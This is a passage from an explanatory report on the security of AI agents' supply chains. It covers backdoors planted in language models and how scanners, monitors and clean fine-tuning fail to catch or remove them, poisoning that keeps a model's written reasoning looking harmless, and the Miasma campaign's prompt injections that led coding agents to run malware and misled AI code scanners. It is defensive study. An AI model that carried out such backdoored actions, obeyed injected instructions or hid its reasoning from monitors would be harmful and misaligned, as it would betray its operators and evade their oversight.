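The scanner relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise parts of their training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. Repeating this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token produces varied text. In 12 poisoned versions of one model, the training examples that came out most often all contained the trigger, and the models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

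A program then looks for strings of characters that recur in the collection, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA, and cuts them into short candidate triggers. It places each candidate in front of ordinary questions and measures three effects on the model. The first is on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. With a real trigger, the tokens of the question give little weight to the trigger, while the trigger's own tokens attend to one another. The second is on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the output is, which falls when the model switches to a fixed response. The third is how unlikely the model's usual answer has become. The scanner combines them into a score for each candidate x, averaged over the questions p:

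L(x) = average of [γ · L_attention(x, p) + δ · L_entropy(x, p) + ζ · L_divergence(x, p)],

where γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. The ten candidates with the lowest scores go on to a final check, in which the scanner compares the model's answers with and without the candidate. If any of the ten changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The search does not have to find the exact trigger, because inputs close to it also activate many backdoors. In a model with only 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The effect varied between models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response.

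Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models, with up to 14 billion weights, and 13 clean ones. Forty-one of the poisoned models repeated a fixed hostile sentence when the trigger appeared, and the scanner detected 36 of them. The other six wrote insecure code, and it detected five. It raised no false alarms. When it missed a poisoned model, it had either failed to pick the trigger out of the leaked text or ranked the trigger too low. Two competing methods did worse on the same models. On the poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they detected 77% and 42%, while the Microsoft scanner detected 83%.

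Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would still produce no false alarms about one time in 18. A rate that high would matter little to a company checking one model, which can investigate an alarm by hand, but a repository that scanned 10,000 clean models would have about 2,000 false alarms to investigate.

The final check also makes more assumptions than the search. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure to recognise changed answers that were fixed sentences and another for insecure code, and they suggest that users could write others for other behaviour. For the purchasing agent, the measure would have to compare tool calls, such as whether the agent sends an email or which supplier it picks. The published tests did not include a backdoor of that sort. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works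 best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends using it as one of several defences. The scanner also requires the model's weights, so customers who rent a model over the internet cannot use it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about the scanner could use extra training to make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger. Syros and Pallakonda and their colleagues used training sets that paired each poisoned example with a clean twin, which may already make a backdoor more selective in this way.

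The trigger may also be something other than a fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions earlier designs in which the trigger is split into small pieces across a conversation, or is fine-tuning itself. If fine-tuning is the trigger, the backdoor starts working only after the pump maker has trained the model on its own traces, and a scan of the downloaded weights would find no trigger phrase.

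A later experiment suggests that the leakage step may not work well for triggers based on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment did not run the full scanner, which prompts the model differently and samples in many more ways. Still, the search for recurring strings has little to find when a trigger has no fixed wording.

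Qin, Hua and colleagues attempted an easier task, in which the investigator already knows the malicious action and wants to find out what triggers it. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the action, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked for simple, purpose-built backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. So the scanner's 41 successes out of 47 apply to one family of backdoors, in which a fixed phrase switches on an easily recognised behaviour.

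### Watching what the agent does

A monitor examines an agent's inputs and actions as the agent works, so it can respond to a backdoor that no earlier test found. Boisvert and colleagues ran two guardrail models, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, beside agents they had fine-tuned on a teacher's poisoned recordings. In the shop, the agents leaked data in every triggered task, with or without a guardrail. On the websites, the attack success rate was 91.7% without a guardrail, 84.6% with LlamaFirewall and 92.7% with Granite Guardian.

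They also tested *Watch the Weights*, a method by Zhong and Raghunathan, on a backdoored base model that a customer had fine-tuned. The method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and reduces the difference to a few main directions of change. It then records the range of how strongly the model's internal activity lines up with those directions on a set of normal tasks, and flags any later task where the activity falls outside that range.

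*Watch the Weights* caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless airline-service tasks and all of the harmless website tasks. Boisvert and colleagues blame the false alarms on the examples of normal work used for comparison. In the airline setting, nearly all of these came from a general collection of tool calls, so ordinary airline requests looked abnormal. For the website tasks, they used 10,000 traces from a different project in the same simulated environment, which did not help. Better examples might reduce the false alarms, but a company would need to collect them from an agent it already knew to be clean.

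The value of an alarm depends on how rare attacks are as well as on how many the detector catches. Let p be the share of tasks that contain the trigger, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless tasks that it flags. The probability that an alarm is right is

p·d / [p·d + (1 − p)·f].

Suppose one task in 1,000 contains the trigger. Out of a million tasks, 1,000 contain it, and the detector flags them all. It also flags 97% of the other 999,000, which is 969,030 false alarms. Only about 0.1% of its alarms are correct, about the same as picking tasks at random.

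A much lower rate of false alarms would still leave a lot of checking. If the rate were 1% and every attack were caught, about one alarm in 11 would be for a real attack. The rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. The pump maker might accept a worse ratio for payments to new accounts, which are few and expensive to get wrong, but its staff could not investigate an alarm on almost every catalogue search.

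A monitor can also read an agent's written reasoning, which would have revealed Syros and colleagues' backdoor. Buyers shouldn't rely on this check, however. Syros and colleagues cite a study in which Severi, Mirza and colleagues poisoned a model so that it produced the attacker's output while its written reasoning looked harmless.

### Training the backdoor away

A company that cannot rule out a backdoor by testing may not be able to overwrite one with its own training either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully except when a trigger appeared. One model repeated a hostile sentence when triggered, and another wrote insecure code when its instructions gave a certain year. The researchers then applied the usual safety training methods: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that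 cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to react to them. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

Those models answered questions or wrote code. Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in a software agent survives when a customer trains a downloaded model further to adapt it. Their trigger was a comment in the code the agent reads, which was meant to make the agent run a command that uploads a file of secret keys to the attacker. The attacker knew the agent's type of task and its scaffolding, but had no access to the customer's training data. Before any further training, all three models ran the malicious command in 100 of 100 triggered trials.

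The customer then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean traces of successful software repairs, and then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 other repair tasks. The table shows how often the trigger still worked. The attacker had trained the "prepared" backdoor further before release to make it last.

| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | Prepared backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
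|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Clean fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction in the backdoors' success rates, and reinforcement learning changed them very little. Zhan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened a backdoor. In a second set of trials, in which the trigger appeared as early as possible in the session, the success rate of the ordinary backdoor in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% after reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the increase amounts to six more successes, and the researchers say they have not established whether it would recur. It is safer to conclude that reinforcement learning does not remove what remains of a backdoor after fine-tuning.

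Other experiments had the same result. Boisvert and colleagues gave a poisoned shop agent three rounds of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. Its task completion rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its attack success rate stayed at almost 100%. The training rewarded the agent for finishing tasks and never included the trigger, so it never penalised the leak. Syros and colleagues repaired their poisoned models in the same way, so a customer who tries to remove a backdoor with this training may be repeating what the attacker did to make the model look sound.

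### Why clean training erodes some backdoors

Zhan and colleagues analysed how a single step of clean fine-tuning, one small change to the weights, affects the backdoor. They define a backdoor loss L, which is low when the model is very likely to carry out the malicious action on seeing the trigger. After one step of clean training,

L(after) ≈ L(before) − η (G_b · G_c),

where η is the size of the step. G_b and G_c are gradients: lists of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the backdoor loss and the error on clean examples. Their product is positive when the changes that improve the model's normal work also strengthen the backdoor, and negative when those changes weaken it.

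The equation suggests two ways for a backdoor to last. *Backdoor strength* is how firmly the model links the trigger with the action at the start, so a stronger backdoor can weaken more before it fails. *Gradient compatibility* is how far clean training pushes the model towards the backdoor behaviour, calculated as the product above divided by the length of G_b. When Zhan and colleagues varied strength and held compatibility nearly constant, the share of attacks that still succeeded after clean fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. All these models had started from the same backdoored model. Models with a 100% attack success rate on delivery can therefore differ greatly in how long the backdoor will last.

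The prepared backdoors scored higher on both measures. In the 7B model, the attacker's extra training raised strength from 10.9 to 14.3 and compatibility from −0.079 to +0.016. When Zhan and colleagues left out the part of this training that increased strength, only 5% of attacks survived fine-tuning. When they left out the part that improved compatibility, the model ran the malicious command on 99% of ordinary inputs, which would have exposed the backdoor. Clean training soon removed this behaviour.

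The equation holds only for a single small step, but the customer took 3,000. Compatibility can change over those steps, and the attacker had to estimate it from other clean data. This may be why fine-tuning still eroded the prepared backdoors, even though their compatibility was positive at the start.

More training helped mainly when the data was new. Zhan and colleagues first fine-tuned the 7B model that had the ordinary backdoor for another 3,100 steps on the same traces, which reduced attack success only from 20% to 17%. Continuing from near that point with 4,871 traces the model had not seen reduced it to 2%. However, these traces came from failed repairs, and the experiment did not show whether the agent could still do its job well afterwards. It also did not include a prepared backdoor. A customer who tries this would do better to find different data than to reuse the old, but could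 not measure success without knowing the trigger.

### Why another study found over 90% survival

Boisvert and colleagues found clean fine-tuning much less effective at removing backdoors. They poisoned models heavily, at rates of 50% for customer service and 25% for websites, then trained them further on clean data. The customer-service backdoor still worked in more than 90% of tasks, and the website backdoor worked in all of them.

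Some of the gap may come from how much clean training the models received and how relevant it was. For customer service, the clean sets contained 1,000 to 5,000 examples, of which only 70 were airline tasks like those in the final test and the rest were general examples of tool use. Zhan and colleagues used 5,000 full traces of the same kind of work as in their tests, and trained the model on each about five times. But relevance cannot explain the website result, because the clean data in that case came from the same collection that the attacker had poisoned.

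The two studies also counted success differently. Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked data at any point in the task. Zhan and colleagues stopped the agent right after the trigger and checked a single response. If an agent had a 20% chance of running the command at each of ten independent opportunities, it would run it at least once in about 89% of tasks (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The true effect is probably smaller, because real opportunities are not independent and the trigger may drop out of view, but an agent that runs the command in 20% of single responses could still run it in far more than 20% of long tasks.

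The backdoors may also have differed in strength. The website data contained around 11,000 poisoned examples, compared with 2,345 in the software study, but Boisvert and colleagues did not measure strength or compatibility. Overlap between the tasks used at different stages may matter too. In an earlier version of their experiment, Zhan and colleagues allowed some of the same tasks to appear in the sets used to plant the backdoor, clean the model and test it. With this overlap, the ordinary backdoor survived fine-tuning in 40% of trials for the 7B model and 49% for the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% when the tasks were separate. The website experiment may have had similar overlap, because its poisoned and clean data came from the same source.

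Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. For the pump maker, the lower figures are nearly as worrying as the higher ones, because an agent that handles thousands of catalogue pages can leak a quote even if the success rate per page is low. An attacker who has read the research can also prepare the model in advance.

A backdoor is easier to deal with when the defender already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German when a known trigger appears. It used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity down into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, and switching off certain others suppressed the change of language. The features that detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the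 behaviour, so a defender who removed only the best detectors might leave the backdoor working. The method could help after an incident, when investigators have the text that triggered the agent, but a buyer cannot use it to find out whether a model has a trigger.

### What cryptography rules out

Better scanners may close some of these gaps, but a mathematical result limits what any scanner can guarantee. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) considers a customer who pays an untrusted firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The paper assumes that the firm controls the training, that the customer has a realistic amount of computing time, and that certain problems underlying modern cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

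The first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The firm adds a verification step to the original model. When an input contains a valid signature, hidden in small changes to its data, the model gives the answer the firm wants. A customer who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly find any input on which this model differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. However, someone who could inspect the model's internals might notice the verification step.

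The second construction also withstands inspection, but it covers a much narrower class of models. In one training method, random Fourier features, the early part of the network consists of random numbers and only the last layer learns from data. The dishonest firm draws those random numbers from a specially prepared distribution. Even for a customer with the full weights and the training data, distinguishing them from numbers an honest firm would draw is as hard as solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

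Language models learn all their layers from data, so the second proof does not apply to them directly. The first construction could in principle work with any program, including a language model, if an attacker found a way to build the verification step into the weights. In 2024, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues took a step towards this by building cryptographic checks into transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, so that a defender holding the weights cannot work out an input that activates the backdoor. They do not claim that the checks themselves are impossible to spot.

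The theorem therefore rules out a scanner guaranteed to work on every model, but it does not show that ordinary poisoning is undetectable. No such proof exists for backdoors planted by fine-tuning, and Microsoft's results show that some of them leave traces.

One response to the theorem is to remove a backdoor without first detecting it, as *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) proposes. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule f, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. To find f(x), the customer picks a random r, submits x + r and r instead of x, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The random shift destroys any trigger in x. The customer can repeat this with many values of r and combine the results to recover the right answer, even if the model is wrong on a small share of inputs.

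This defence needs no access to the weights, and it works against backdoors that nobody could find. But the correct answers must follow a known type of mathematical rule, such as a linear or polynomial one. The pump maker could not use the defence on the purchasing agent, because no such rule connects a supplier's catalogue page with the right order to place.

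## Verifying where models and tools came from

No available test can show that a model is free of backdoors, so the pump maker also has reason to check who made its model and whether anyone has altered it since. These checks rely on provenance, a verifiable record of who made a component, from what, and how. Most of the methods were designed for ordinary software and fit models and agents' tools less well.

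### The checks, from exact version to update

The company first has to identify the file it is checking. A name such as "version 1" is often a label that the publisher can move to new files. In June 2026 GitHub, where many programmers publish their code, disabled a Microsoft component that other companies used to deploy software, and every automated job that referred to it by the label "v1" failed. As OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* points out, such a job runs whatever GitHub supplies under that label. A commit identifier, a code that depends on the files and their history, always refers to the same content. The company also has to check that the package name is the right one. Yang and colleagues describe attackers who register package names that language models tend to invent, so an agent that installs its own tools may fetch an attacker's package.

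Next, the company computes a hash to check whether its file is identical to the one the publisher listed. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Comparing hashes would therefore expose the neuron edits by Zeng and colleagues, provided the company had recorded the original file's hash before the edits and kept it where the attacker could not change it. A hash on the same web page as the download gives little protection, because anyone who can replace the file can probably replace the hash.

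A digital signature connects the hash to a publisher. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, the settings and the vocabulary. The model-signing tool of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, signs a list of all their hashes, so a customer can detect missing, added or altered files.

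A valid signature gives a company little assurance unless it knows who holds the key. If a publisher uses the same key for years, a thief can sign software with it until somebody notices the theft. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware on two employees' devices gave attackers access to code repositories containing the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. OpenAI found no malicious software signed with the certificates, but it replaced them, arranged for Apple's checks to reject new software signed with the old ones, and gave Mac users about a month to update their apps.

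Sigstore, a free signing service that the OpenSSF tool supports, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, or an automated job proves its identity. Sigstore then issues a certificate that is valid for about ten minutes and records the signature in a public log. An attacker has no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who controls the account or job can obtain a new certificate. The customer still has to know which account or job should have signed.

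The company reads an attestation, a signed statement about a component, to learn how the publisher made the file. A build attestation names the source code, the system that turned it into a finished package, and the settings used. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry framework, grades how well such statements are protected. At Build Level 1, a record of how the package was built exists but is easy to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the record. At Level 3, the service must also prevent builds from influencing one another and prevent the code being built from accessing the signing key. Version 1.2 of SLSA adds a separate source track, which records who changed the source code and whether anyone reviewed the change.

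A bill of materials lists the components inside a product, with their versions, suppliers and, ideally, hashes. It is mainly useful when someone discovers that a component is malicious and every customer needs to know whether they have it. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, gained fields for AI models and datasets in 2023 and 2024. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, extends the idea to skills, with a program that produces a CycloneDX list of everything an agent has installed. However, the formats only define where information goes, so a developer can enter "web text" in the dataset field and still have a correctly formatted bill of materials.

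The company has to repeat these checks at every update, because the next version may be malicious even if the current one is clean. It can also wait before installing new versions. OpenAI had been introducing a setting that blocks package versions below a minimum age, but the two affected devices didn't have it yet. In the same attack, malicious versions of the programming kits from the AI company Mistral were online for only about three hours, according to Mistral (2026). A one-day delay would have kept them out of the pump maker's systems, though it would also delay urgent security fixes by a day.

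### Where the record of a model stops

The pump maker would get a far less complete record for the purchasing agent's model than it could for well-run ordinary software.

| Part of the model's history | What the company can check | Where the record stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Usually a general description | Before the individual documents |
| Developer's training run | An attestation, if the developer issued one | At the developer's account of the run |
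| Published weights | Hashes, and a signature if there is one | At the account that signed or uploaded them |
| Data vendor's traces | A hash and perhaps a signature for the delivery | At the vendor, without the person or model that recorded each trace |
| The company's own traces and fine-tuning | Full logs of sessions, settings and results | Nowhere, if the company kept the logs |

The gap at the top matters most. Even if the developer signed a hash of the whole collection, the signature would show only that the data had not changed since then, and any text an attacker had planted on the web would already be in it. To do better, the developer would have to record the source of each of billions of web pages and judge whether that source was trustworthy. The vendor's traces are few enough that the pump maker could demand the date, the website and the person or model behind each one, and refuse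 a delivery without them.

When the build record of ordinary software is in doubt, an independent party can rebuild the program from the same source on its own machines and compare the results, since a poisoned build will differ from a clean one (SLSA, 2026). The pump maker can't do this with its base model because it lacks the training data and the thousands of chips needed. Even an honest attempt to repeat the training would probably give different weights, because chips working in parallel add numbers in varying order and round them differently, and these small differences grow as training continues. For most models, the customer has to rely on the developer's account of the training.

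Even the weights are often unsigned. Schorlemmer and colleagues compared signing practices in four public software registries in 2024. Signatures were nearly universal on Maven Central, which requires them, and rare on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. They concluded that a registry's policy affects signing far more than news of attacks does. The comparison predates the OpenSSF tool, so it doesn't measure how many publishers have adopted that tool. NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025, but this is weak evidence about the many small publishers whose compressed and fine-tuned copies customers download. Bhardwaj reports that the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, required neither a signature nor a review before publication.

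If a model is unsigned, the company can still hash its download and compare the result with the hash listed in the repository. A match rules out damage or tampering during the download, but someone could have taken over the developer's account and replaced the weights in the repository.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Statistical tests can recover part of a missing written record by showing whether one model descends from another. The pump maker might use these tests to check whether a model sold as newly trained is a modified copy of an older model, perhaps one with a known backdoor.

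Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need only the models' outputs. They give a suspected child model c and a suspected parent p the same prompts and measure how often the two choose the same next token. They then compare this agreement with the agreement between c and a set of unrelated models u₁, …, uₙ. The test reports descent if

agreement(c, p) > agreement(c, uᵢ) for every i,

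by a margin too large for chance. Suppose the seller's model agrees with the older one on 70% of 1,000 prompts, and with the most similar unrelated model on 50%. Random variation in the choice of prompts would account for only a few points of that gap. The unrelated models have to be a fair comparison, however. If the seller's model and the suspected parent both specialise in German and the others don't, the two may agree more often without any common origin.

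The test was run on more than 600 models of up to 4 billion weights. It found 80–90% of the links that existed, and 90–95% of the links it reported were real. It is accurate enough for deciding which models to investigate, but its results would be a weak basis for accusing a seller.

With both sets of weights, an investigator can use a more exact method by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, since a network gives the same output if someone shuffles them and reconnects them accordingly. If two developers started from separate random weights, neuron 40 in one model has no special connection with neuron 40 in the other. In a fine-tuned copy, the two neurons began as the same one and usually still resemble each other. The test measures how well the neurons match in their actual order, shuffles one model's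 neurons T times and measures again after each shuffle. If k of the shuffled versions match at least as well as the actual order, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + T)

is the probability of so good a match between independently trained models. With 99 shuffles and no equal match, p is 0.01. The method identified all the related pairs among 210 pairs of open-weight models. A dishonest seller could defeat this simple version by shuffling the neurons before publication, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a test that first works out which neurons correspond.

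Neither test can show what happened to a model after it split from its parent. The poisoned coding models that Syros and colleagues built would correctly pass as descendants of the open-weight models they started from. Lineage tests are more useful once someone has found a backdoor in a base model, because they can help to identify the fine-tuned copies that may have inherited it.

### The Miasma campaign

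In May and June 2026, attackers repeatedly took over the processes that software publishers use to build and sign their packages. The May attacks were called Mini Shai-Hulud, and a variant called Miasma appeared at the end of that month. Both were worms that stole credentials from one victim and used them to infect the next.

On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of web-programming libraries. The malicious versions appeared on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The attack used a worm that later infected more than 170 packages from several publishers.

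According to SLSA's reconstruction of the attack, TanStack had an automated job that ran code proposed by outsiders with the project's own privileges. The attackers proposed a change whose code planted files in a cache, a shared store of downloaded material that later jobs reuse. When TanStack's release job loaded those files, their code took a temporary token that proved the job's identity from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The attestations on the malicious packages had valid signatures and correctly named TanStack's repository, its release job and the build service, so a customer's check for the expected builder would have passed.

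Several reports said that these packages carried SLSA Level 3 attestations. SLSA's maintainers reply that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, and that a Level 3 service would have prevented the attack because it must not let one build plant entries in another build's cache. They have an interest in that conclusion, but SLSA's written rules support it. The maintainers also accept that Level 3 does not address the unsafe job that let the outsiders in. A simpler check would have raised the alarm within minutes, because both release jobs that published malicious packages had ended in failure, and a failed job should not publish anything.

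In other attacks in the campaign, the malicious packages had no matching release in the publisher's repository. A malicious version of Mistral's kit appeared on PyPI, the Python registry, but GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* notes that Mistral's repository contained no corresponding commit or release job. On 19 May someone uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package with about 417,000 downloads a month, and OpenSourceMalware found no matching release in Microsoft's repository. Any customer who required an attestation from the publisher's usual release job would have rejected all four versions.

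On 1 June, Miasma reached 32 npm packages from the software company Red Hat, three of which were for MCP. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) attributes the attack to a compromised GitHub account that pushed unauthorised changes to the source code. Red Hat removed the malicious versions and, based on its findings as of 3 June, saw no need for customers to do anything. Microsoft (2026) found that the attackers had published through Red Hat's legitimate release process, so more than 90 malicious versions carried authentic provenance signatures.

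Level 3 would probably not have helped Red Hat. If the malicious code was already in the source, an isolated build service would have packaged it and named the source correctly. The source track is more relevant because a customer could refuse any package whose source changes lacked a second person's approval, so an attacker with one stolen account would need another to approve the change.

The worm also republished other packages that its victims maintained, with provenance attestations that Microsoft calls forged. It obtained these through Sigstore using its victims' identities, so their signatures may well have passed verification. By 3 June the worm had reached 57 more packages, including the voice-AI company Vapi's official software development kit, which is downloaded over 408,000 times a month according to Securonix (2026).

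The next attack bypassed the registries. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a malicious change to the source repository of durabletask. The change was falsely dated to 2020, and its description mentioned an edit that it did not contain. It added configuration files that made coding tools, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, run the malware when a programmer opened the project. For Cursor, another coding tool, the attackers used a prompt injection that presented running the malware as part of setting up the project. Signing the finished package does not prevent this attack, because the victim opens the source code and never installs the package. NSFOCUS believes that the attackers used credentials from the attack of 19 May, which they had either obtained again or which had stayed valid for 17 days.

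On 5 June GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. Press reports disagree on what to call them. Goodin (2026), in *For the 2nd time in weeks, Microsoft packages laced with credential stealer*, calls them packages, while The Hacker News (2026) calls them compromised projects. OpenSourceMalware's list of names shows that all 73 are repositories: 49 in Microsoft's Azure organisation on GitHub, 13 in its collection of Azure samples, ten under the company's own name and one for documentation.

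The list shows the repositories GitHub disabled, which may be many more than the worm infected. It includes documentation for Windows drivers, and OpenSourceMalware called the connection with Miasma circumstantial at the time. Microsoft told The Hacker News that it had removed "some repositories" while it investigated "potential malicious content", and had notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded some of it. It later told Expert Insights that all the repositories were back after review (*Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*). Neither statement gives the number of repositories that contained malware, so 73 is best read as an upper limit for this episode.

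A further wave of the campaign infected 23 packages on PyPI, some genuine and others named to resemble popular libraries or MCP connectors. Some of the malicious files also contained a prompt injection intended to mislead AI systems that scan code for malware. On 9 June someone published what they claimed was the full Miasma code, which according to Dataminr targets 15 AI coding agents. On 24 June an attacker took over another npm account. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the attacker updated all of the chosen packages in less than three seconds.

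### What a valid record proves

A valid provenance record shows only that the file has not changed since someone signed it, that the signer controlled a certain identity at the time, and, if there is an attestation, which source and build system the signer's service recorded. To conclude that the file is safe, the customer also needs to know that the source was harmless, that the build added nothing, and that the right person controlled the identity. The records in the Red Hat and TanStack cases were authentic, but Red Hat's source was no longer harmless, TanStack's build had added something, and attackers controlled the identity in both cases.

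The same problem can arise with models even when nothing is stolen. Suppose an honest developer trains a model on web text that includes planted documents, signs the weights, and publishes them with a complete attestation. The record of who made the model and how is accurate, but the model has a backdoor. The developer doesn't know about it, so checking the developer's honesty wouldn't reveal it. NSFOCUS concludes from Miasma that signature checks and audits of software components failed almost completely.

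Judging provenance only by the attacks that got past it understates its value. Without any checks, the pump maker is exposed to anyone who can alter a file on a download server, upload a package under a similar name or steal the password to a registry account. A strict check forces the attacker to control the publisher's source code, build process or signing identity. It would have stopped the malicious durabletask packages, because the attacker could upload to PyPI but, at that point, had not gone through Microsoft's release process. SLSA similarly describes Level 2 as good protection against impostor packages, because an impostor cannot produce provenance from the real project's repository.

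Provenance also makes recalls possible. Microsoft published the exact names and version numbers of the malicious Red Hat packages, and a company with complete bills of materials could search for them in minutes. A company without bills of materials would have to inspect every machine. Likewise, if a security researcher finds a backdoor in a model's weights, the hash of those weights identifies every unchanged copy, even if it has been renamed. Modified copies have different hashes, so finding them requires a bill of materials that names the base model, or a lineage test.

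Assigning responsibility is the weakest of the three benefits. A signature shows whose account or release process an attacker used, so investigators know where to begin and customers know whom to ask for a correction, but it doesn't show who the attacker was. NSFOCUS attributes Miasma to TeamPCP, a criminal group that Google Cloud had already linked to attacks on several registries since February. But TeamPCP had published the code of Mini Shai-Hulud in May, so anyone could have adapted it, and Dataminr describes the person who released the Miasma code as unknown. A careless customer might even blame the victim, whose name was on the malicious packages.

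Researchers have also proposed safeguards for agents much more often than they have tested them. Truong-Le and colleagues, who class signing and provenance checks as preventive controls, found that only 278 of 660 claimed links between a safeguard and an attack were based on a direct test. There is good reason to think that provenance checks keep out many attackers, but no one has measured how many.

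The company needs a separate check of behaviour, such as a backdoor scan for the model. For skills, Bhardwaj built a program that compares what a skill's code can do with what the skill declares. On 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, it raised no false alarms and, going by its overall score, missed 20 of the malicious ones. Most of that success may come from recognising familiar tricks. The malicious skills came largely from known attacks, and Bhardwaj found that tracing the flow of information through a skill caught nothing that simple pattern matching had missed.

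### Tools that run on the publisher's server

All of these checks work only if the customer has a file to check. The pump maker can hash the purchasing agent's catalogue connector because the connector runs on the company's own computers. The freight-rate service runs on its publisher's server. The agent sends it an address and a weight and receives a price, but the pump maker never receives the code, which the publisher can replace between calls. The same limitation applies to rented language models and to most of the commercial agents that Staufer and colleagues examined.

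The publisher could state the hash of the code it runs, but the customer couldn't check that hash against the program actually in use. A dishonest publisher could announce the hash of a clean version and run another, or run the clean version for everyone except the pump maker. The certificate that secures the connection shows that the agent has reached the right company's server, but not which code the server is running.

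The customer can hash the part it receives, such as an MCP server's tool descriptions. Bhardwaj mentions a program, MCPShield, that stores hashes of a server's configuration to detect later changes. If the freight company or an intruder adds an instruction to a tool's description, the description will no longer match its stored hash, and the scaffolding can refuse to use the tool. This check will not detect an intruder who changes only the code, because the description and its hash stay the same.

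Some processors can sign a measurement of the software they have loaded, a technique called remote attestation. A customer could compare the measurement with the hash of a version that the customer or a trusted auditor had inspected. The customer would then have to trust the chip's maker instead of the publisher's word. The measurement would cover the program, but not the database of freight rates or any other service that the program calls. Attestation works only if the publisher offers it and lets someone inspect the code.

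The pump maker can decide tool by tool whether this uncertainty is acceptable. It could insist on a local copy of any tool that handles contracts or competing quotes, pin the version and check each update. A hosted service may be good enough for freight rates, since it receives little confidential information and a buyer can compare its prices with another carrier's.

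## How authority passes between agents without permission

The pump maker can verify every component of its purchasing agent and still not control what that agent lets other agents do. An agent delegates a task by sending another agent a description of it, usually with a credential for the files or systems the task requires. Under the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), agents find each other through "agent cards", which describe what each agent can do and where to reach it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* explains that an agent delegating a task uses these cards to decide which agent will do it. A model may therefore choose the other agent, and what to send it, while the buyer isn't watching.

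### One token, from the buyer to the quotation agent

The credential is often a bearer token, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it. Suppose the buyer logs in at 9 a.m., and the pump maker's login service issues a token to the purchasing agent. The token names the buyer, allows its holder to read drawings and contracts and to place orders, and expires at 5 p.m. The service signs it so that nobody can change these terms unnoticed.

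The buyer then asks for 2,000 bearings. The purchasing agent delegates the search for prices to the quotation agent. The quotation agent needs the bearing's technical drawing to show suppliers, so the purchasing agent attaches its token to the message. The quotation agent presents the token to the company's document server and requests the drawing. The server checks the signature, the expiry time and the permission to read drawings, finds nothing wrong and sends the file. It records in its log that the buyer opened the drawing at 10:14.

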